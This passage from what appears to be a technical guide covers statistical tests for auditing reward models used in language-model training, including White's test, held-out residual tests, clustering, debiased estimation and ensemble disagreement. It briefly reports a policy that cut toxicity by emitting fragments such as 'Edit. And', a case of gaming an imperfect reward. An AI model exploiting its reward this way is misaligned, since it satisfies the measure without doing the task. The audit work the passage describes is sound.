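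An equivalence test suits these comparisons because the win rate measures what the developer cares about. The auditor might require the data to rule out a drop in win rate of more than 2 percentage points from the top-scoring responses at n = 64 to those at n = 256.

To imitate KL-regularised training, the auditor can draw from the sampled responses with probability proportional to exp(score/β). Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. A sample that large has only a 56% chance of containing a flaw that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

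Sampling also cannot move as far from the base model as training can. Best-of-256 has a KL divergence of at most about 4.5 from the base model, and matching a trained policy with a divergence of 20 would take roughly a billion responses per prompt. In that case, the auditor has to train a policy with the planned recipe, save copies along the way, and have people compare each copy's responses with the previous copy's. A second run with a weaker KL penalty can reveal flaws that would appear in the planned run only if it went on longer.

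Excellent responses are rare in all these samples unless the policy is already strong. Since mistakes among the best responses do the most harm, the auditor can add responses from stronger language models or from experts. The auditor should report the reward model's accuracy on these added responses separately, because its scores may reflect another writer's style rather than quality.

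## Where the borrowed tests fail on deep reward models

Most of an auditor's tests come from statistics and economics and were designed for models with a handful of parameters. Their usual critical values assume that the model has a fixed number of parameters, that the data identify all of them, and that fitting reaches the maximum of the likelihood. They also assume a formula for the covariance of the estimates, independent observations, and alternatives chosen before seeing the data. A reward model with billions of weights usually breaks all of these assumptions. Most tests that use its weights then fail, though tests that use only its predictions can still work.

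### White's information matrix test

White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, proposed a test that compares two matrices. Let f be the probability that the model gives to an observation, and let g be the gradient of log f, which lists how log f changes with each parameter. The matrices are

A = −E[second derivatives of log f]

B = E[g gᵀ]

If the model is correct, A equals B at the true parameters, because the probabilities of all possible observations add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. Differentiating that sum once shows that g averages zero under the model. Differentiating it again shows that the averages of the second derivatives and of g gᵀ sum to zero.

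In a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score, let d be the list of feature differences between the two responses, p the predicted probability and e the residual. Then A is the average of p(1 − p)ddᵀ and B is the average of e²ddᵀ. Because each vote is either 0 or 1,

e² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p) · e

White's test is therefore a conditional moment test whose weights come from the model. Each weight is (1 − 2p) times a product of two feature differences. The auditor doesn't have to specify an alternative. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) lists omitted variables, nonlinearity, a wrong link function and heterogeneity among the errors the test can detect.

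Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ that multiplies the quality gap between two responses. The gap is 1 in half the pairs and 4 in the other half. The right weight is 1, but one vote in five is a coin toss. The best fit is θ = 0.55, with A = 0.85 and B = 0.92. With 1,000 comparisons, the difference between A and B is about 2.6 standard errors, so the test rejects with a p-value of about 0.01.

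The test is less reliable with more parameters, because k parameters give k(k + 1)/2 equations to check. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016) note in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification* that this instability kept most researchers from using the test outside linear regression. In their simulations of logistic regression, versions that compared fewer quantities worked better. Their theory also requires that there is a single best set of parameters and that the matrices A and B are positive definite, which means that any small change to the parameters affects the predictions.

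### Redundant weights

A linear layer on top of 4,096 features already gives 8.4 million equations. A deep network also breaks the requirement of a unique best fit, because different weights can fit the data equally well. Comparisons can't determine a constant that the last layer adds to every score. Many networks also contain units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every score the same.

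Along such a direction the gradient is zero for every comparison, so B is zero there, and at the best fit A is too. The equality therefore holds there whatever the labellers did, and the test must invert a covariance matrix that has no inverse. Statisticians call such models singular. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), neural networks of almost any architecture are singular. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) warn that classical inference does not apply to them. The estimates may not be approximately normal even with a lot of data, so the chi-squared critical values are no longer justified.

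Redundant weights are harmless in themselves, because changing them leaves the rewards the same or changes them only by a constant. But they cause trouble for the tests, and so do nearly redundant weights. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) notes that most eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, are close to zero. Classical formulas for the covariance divide by these eigenvalues, so a tiny one implies an enormous variance. The paper keeps only the large eigenvalues when it computes a related criterion, but the result then depends on the cutoff.

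### Early stopping, penalties and memorisation

The equality holds at the true parameters, but training often stops elsewhere. In the earlier one-weight model without any careless votes, θ = 1 is exactly right. If a penalty on large weights or an early stop leaves θ at 0.7, A is 0.54 and B is 0.25. The test would reject decisively, although the Bradley–Terry assumption is true and the model ranks every pair correctly. Only the scale is wrong, which is harmless for best-of-n selection.

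Training for too long also breaks the equality. If a network has memorised its training votes and gives every chosen response a probability of 99%, then e² is 0.0001 and p(1 − p) is 0.0099. For a linear last layer, this makes B 1% of A on the training data, regardless of how the labellers made their choices.

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, show that deep-learning theory often treats the noise covariance and curvature matrices as equivalent, but that this holds only under restrictive conditions that deep networks typically violate. An auditor should therefore expect a test of this equivalence to reject it for an ordinary network, and the rejection gives little information about the reward.

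A calculation mistake can have the opposite effect. *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as Generalization Measures for DNNs Close to NTK Regime* (2026) warns that people often confuse the version of B that uses real labels with one that averages over the model's own predictions. For a linear last layer, the version that averages over predictions equals A by construction, so a test based on it would never reject.

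### Testing predictions instead of weights

The most useful fix is to freeze the network and test its predictions on fresh comparisons, as the residual tests do. If a predicted probability p is correct, the residual has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), regardless of how many weights the network has or when its training stopped.

Testing on held-out data changes the null hypothesis. A classical specification test checks whether any parameters could make the model correct, while a held-out test checks whether this network's predictions are correct. A rejection on held-out data may mean that the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, or that the network had too little data or stopped training too early. Retraining with more data can help separate these explanations. Held-out testing also requires fresh labels.

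White's test can still be useful for a small regression that the auditor fits to held-out votes, with the margin and a length difference as predictors. That model has two coefficients, a unique best fit and only three equations to check.

An auditor who chooses which alternative to test after seeing the results can find a spurious pattern even in held-out data. If the auditor searches 1,000 irrelevant features for a pattern in the residuals, the largest z-score will typically be about 3.4 in absolute value, which would give a p-value of 0.0007 if only that feature had been tested. The auditor can instead search one half of the held-out pairs and test the chosen feature on the other half, but this reduces power. A test that would detect an effect 85% of the time with the full sample would detect it only 56% of the time with half.

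If there are no fresh labels, cross-fitting can make better use of the training set. The auditor divides it into five parts and trains five reward models, each leaving out a different part, then tests each model on the part it has not seen. This uses every comparison for testing. But it requires five training runs, and the result applies to the training recipe rather than the particular network the developer will use.

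### Clustering by prompt and annotator

Votes by the same person or on the same prompt are rarely independent. Suppose 50 annotators judge 20 pairs each, and each annotator's residuals have a pairwise correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average residual is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times what it would be under independence, so a z of 3.0 calculated assuming independence should be about 1.8.

Golden and colleagues suggest treating all of one person's data as a single observation. For a residual test, this means summing the weighted residuals for each annotator and computing the variance from those totals. If each prompt also appears in several pairs, the auditor can add the variances clustered by annotator and by prompt, then subtract the variance clustered by each combination of the two.

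Precision now depends on the number of people and prompts, so no formula can make up for having only ten annotators, even if each casts 10,000 votes. All of a prompt's pairs also have to go in the same data split, because a network trained on one pair may have learned something about the responses in another.

### Bootstrapping and retraining

An auditor has to train the reward model repeatedly to answer questions about the training recipe, such as whether a second run would also produce a model that overrates length. Hausman's test also requires repeated training, because it lacks a reliable variance formula when the estimates come from a deep network.

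Retraining with new random seeds on the same comparisons captures only part of the variation. If seeds and fresh datasets independently vary a length coefficient with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.3, its total standard deviation is 0.5. To measure both sources, the auditor resamples whole annotators or prompts and uses a new seed for each run. All copies of a comparison must go in either the training set or the validation set, or memorisation will lower the validation loss.

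Retraining the whole reward model several times takes a lot of compute, and a few runs give only a rough estimate of the variance. Retraining just the last layer takes much less but leaves out variation in the rest of the network. An overall score can also make a training recipe look more stable than it is. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the overall *RewardBench 2* score of a reward model trained with five seeds varied by about 0.011, but its score in one category varied by 0.072. A gain of 0.05 in that category after a single retraining would be weak evidence of an improvement.

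### Debiased estimation

An auditor can get valid confidence intervals from a flexible model by estimating one well-defined number and correcting the estimate for the model's errors. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026; first released December 2025) does this for demonstrations from an entropy-maximising expert.

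They use the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities as a stand-in for the reward. The two differ only by potential shaping, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. The auditor can therefore estimate the difference in return between two policies, under the same dynamics and discount rate, without identifying the reward.

In a one-step example, an expert takes an action 40% of the time, but a network estimates 50%, and the auditor wants the value of a policy that always takes it. The correct value is log 0.4 = −0.916, while the network gives log 0.5 = −0.693. To compute the correction, the auditor divides the policy's probability for the expert's action by the network's, averages this ratio over fresh demonstrations, and subtracts 1. The ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 in the 40% of demonstrations where the expert takes the action and 0 in the rest, so the correction is 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2. Adding it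 to the network's value gives −0.893, which reduces the error from 0.223 to 0.023.

The remaining error depends on squares and products of errors. The theory therefore holds even if the network learns fairly slowly, provided its error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) and the relevant products shrink faster than n^(−1/2), where n is the number of trajectories. In simulations with 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias from 0.082 to 0.014 for a fixed policy and from 0.064 to 0.009 for one that adapts to the reward. Across all sample sizes, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value between 90% and 97% of the time.

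The method requires the expert to take every action with at least some fixed positive probability. This is plausible for a choice among four treatments but not for a choice among all possible essays, where the correction would divide by tiny probabilities. The method also assumes the discount rate is known. In an application to workers who fall ill, van der Laan and colleagues fixed the reward of working without seeing a doctor at zero. The estimated reward of staying at home without seeing one was 0.18 at a discount rate of 0.90 and 0.86 at 0.99. The interval at each rate does not account for uncertainty about the discount rate.

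Debiasing corrects estimation errors but not false assumptions about the expert. Bugni and Ura (2018), in *Inference in dynamic discrete choice problems under local misspecification*, found a similar limit for a family of older estimators that repeatedly update the predicted choices. Small specification errors shift the estimates, and in large samples extra iterations do not reduce the shift.

Moving a learned reward to a new environment can introduce further error. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares estimating the reward first and then solving the new task with solving both problems together. The joint method removes the main effect of one kind of error in estimating the reward, but it requires the original demonstrations to cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment.

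### When retrained models disagree

Before measuring disagreement, an auditor should canonicalise and normalise the scores, as in a comparison with a reference reward. If three models score the same three responses (2, 1, 0), (7, 6, 5) and (6, 3, 0), their scores then become identical, while a model that scores them (1, 2, 0) still ranks a different response first.

If each pair has a correct ranking, then wherever two models still rank a pair in opposite orders, exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that disagree on 10% of pairs must therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. Disagreement also shows that the data and the training recipe don't determine the reward on those pairs. Agreement between models doesn't put an upper limit on their error rate.

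Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. Their scores for the same response had variances of 3 to 14. Shifts could explain some of this, but the margins between chosen and rejected responses also varied, which shifts could not explain. All ten models were scoring layers on one shared language model, so the experiment doesn't measure variation from retraining the rest of the network.

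Banerjee and colleagues then used the variance to make policy training more cautious about responses whose scores differ across the models. In a simulated choice among three responses, this reduced the chance of doing worse than the starting policy from 39% to 0.15%. But the simulation assumes that each model's score is the true reward plus independent noise. If all the models score a response too high, the variance can be small, and training will favor that response without the added caution. Because the method uses the variance of raw scores, it also counts harmless shifts as uncertainty.

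### Why agreement does not show correctness

If five models each err on 10% of pairs and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on one pair in 100,000. If a shared bias causes four fifths of each model's errors, all five will be wrong on at least 8% of pairs. Retrained reward models share preference data and usually a pretrained language model, so independence is a poor assumption.

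In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed agreed much more, but they overestimated the quality of one another's top choices. Retraining only the final stage would therefore have hidden much of the uncertainty.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma, two families of open language models. Each model scored possible one-word answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. One developer had trained a model on each family using the same preference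 data. The highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma model and variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model.

The comparison used ranks within each prompt, so shifts, rescaling and other monotone transformations cannot explain the result. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, before any reward training. It also persisted when they trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The study doesn't show which family is wrong, since neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is the correct answer. Its one-word replies are also unlike most preference data. But it is strong evidence that the preference data don't fully determine the reward, so the base model can influence it. Retraining ten copies from one base model could easily miss this influence.

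Mixing base models helps, but models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both got a question on the HELM benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% versus 90.5%). These models were answering questions, not scoring responses, but reward models start from language models and could plausibly inherit the same misconceptions.

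### The Alignment Auditor

An auditor can infer a distribution over rewards instead of comparing a few retrained models. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Alignment Auditor* for language models they had trained to avoid toxic text. A toxicity classifier supplied the true reward, so they could check the inferred rewards against it.

For each prompt, they paired a continuation from the trained model with one from the original model and treated the trained model's as preferred. Using the Bradley–Terry formula this way is well founded if the trained model has reached its KL-regularised optimum, because the log odds that a given continuation in the pair came from the trained model then equal its reward minus the other's, divided by β.

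The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed features from the language model. The weights have a normal prior centred on zero, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior describing the weights that remain plausible. Because the exact posterior is hard to compute, Bou and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. They process the data in five rounds, using each round's posterior as the prior for the next.

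They measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the covariance matrix, here the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. For Llama-3.2-1B, it was −196 after a single-round run and −897 after five rounds. They call this a dramatic reduction, but the model has 2,048 features, so the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy on pairs hardly changed, at 76.0% and 75.2%.

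The cause of the narrowing is also unclear, because Bou and colleagues don't report whether the two runs used the same data. If both runs did, exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior in one round or five, so the difference must come from the approximation or its optimisation. If the single round used less data, the five-round posterior is narrower because it received more comparisons, which normally narrow a posterior.

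They also cite a lower log-determinant for an 8-billion-parameter model (−1,285) as evidence that larger models make the reward more identifiable. But that model has twice as many features, and the typical standard deviation of its weights is slightly larger, at 0.85 compared with 0.80 for the smaller model.

A posterior can narrow when the evidence is contradictory. Suppose a reward has one weight, with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the feature difference is 1 in every pair. If 88 of 100 votes favour the feature, the posterior standard deviation is about 0.28. A second round of 100 votes reduces it to 0.21 if the result is the same, but to 0.14 if 88 votes go against the feature. The contradictory votes push the weight towards zero, where each vote is most informative under the Bradley–Terry formula. Conflict therefore narrows the posterior in this example, whereas Bou and colleagues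 propose that a widening posterior would reveal conflict or misspecification.

Treating the weights as independent can also hide the ambiguity that the method is supposed to measure. Suppose profanity and hostility both increase by 1 in each of about 200 close comparisons. The data determine the sum of the two weights but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior. The correct standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71, but treating the weights as independent gives 0.14. An auditor would wrongly conclude that both weights are well identified.

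The uncertainty estimates did help flag unusual text. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance of the inferred reward separated marked from unmarked cases with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The toxicity score's AUC was only 0.55 to 0.58. The variance also correlated at 0.989 with distance from the training data, but much of that correlation follows from the formula, because the variance of a weighted sum grows with the squares of the features. High variance is therefore a reason to distrust a score, though a score with low variance can still be wrong.

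Training new policies gave better evidence that the later rewards were useful. A policy trained on the average reward from the first round avoided toxicity by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Policies trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true reward. The average reward therefore improved, but this result doesn't validate the width of the posterior as a measure of ambiguity, because training did not use the width.

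The narrowing posterior is thus weak evidence of better identification. It describes the remaining uncertainty among linear rewards on one set of features, and Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this model class is restrictive. An auditor could repeat the analysis with wider priors, other features and an approximation that allows correlated weights, then check whether the margins on important pairs stay the same. As a control, the auditor could randomly swap which continuation counts as preferred. If the posterior narrows as much with swapped labels, the narrowing provides no information about the objective.

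### Which tests carry over

The table assumes that fresh labels are available and that every calculation of variance clusters related votes.

| Test | Status for a deep reward model | Repair or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration, conditional moment, Bierens and kernel tests on residuals | Carry over | Freeze the network and use held-out pairs |
| Cycle tests on repeated votes | Carry over | They use the votes and need no network |
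| Perturbation tests on margins | Carry over | Flip the signs of all pairs from one prompt together |
| Tests of patterns found by searching | Need repair | Search and test on separate data, at a cost in power |
| Hausman's test | Needs repair | Estimate the variance of the difference by resampling and retraining |
| J test | Needs repair | Use a few identified quantities with debiased estimates, because counting network weights gives meaningless degrees of freedom |
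| Likelihood-ratio test between two networks | Needs repair | Compare their losses on held-out pairs instead of using chi-squared critical values |
| Agreement among retrained models as a test of correctness | Does not carry over | Shared data and pretraining can produce shared errors |
| Width of a posterior over weights as a test of identification | Does not carry over | It depends on the prior, the features and the approximation, and can shrink when data conflict |
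| White's test on all the weights | Does not carry over | Redundant weights and incomplete training break the equality's assumptions; the test remains usable on a small regression fitted to held-out votes |
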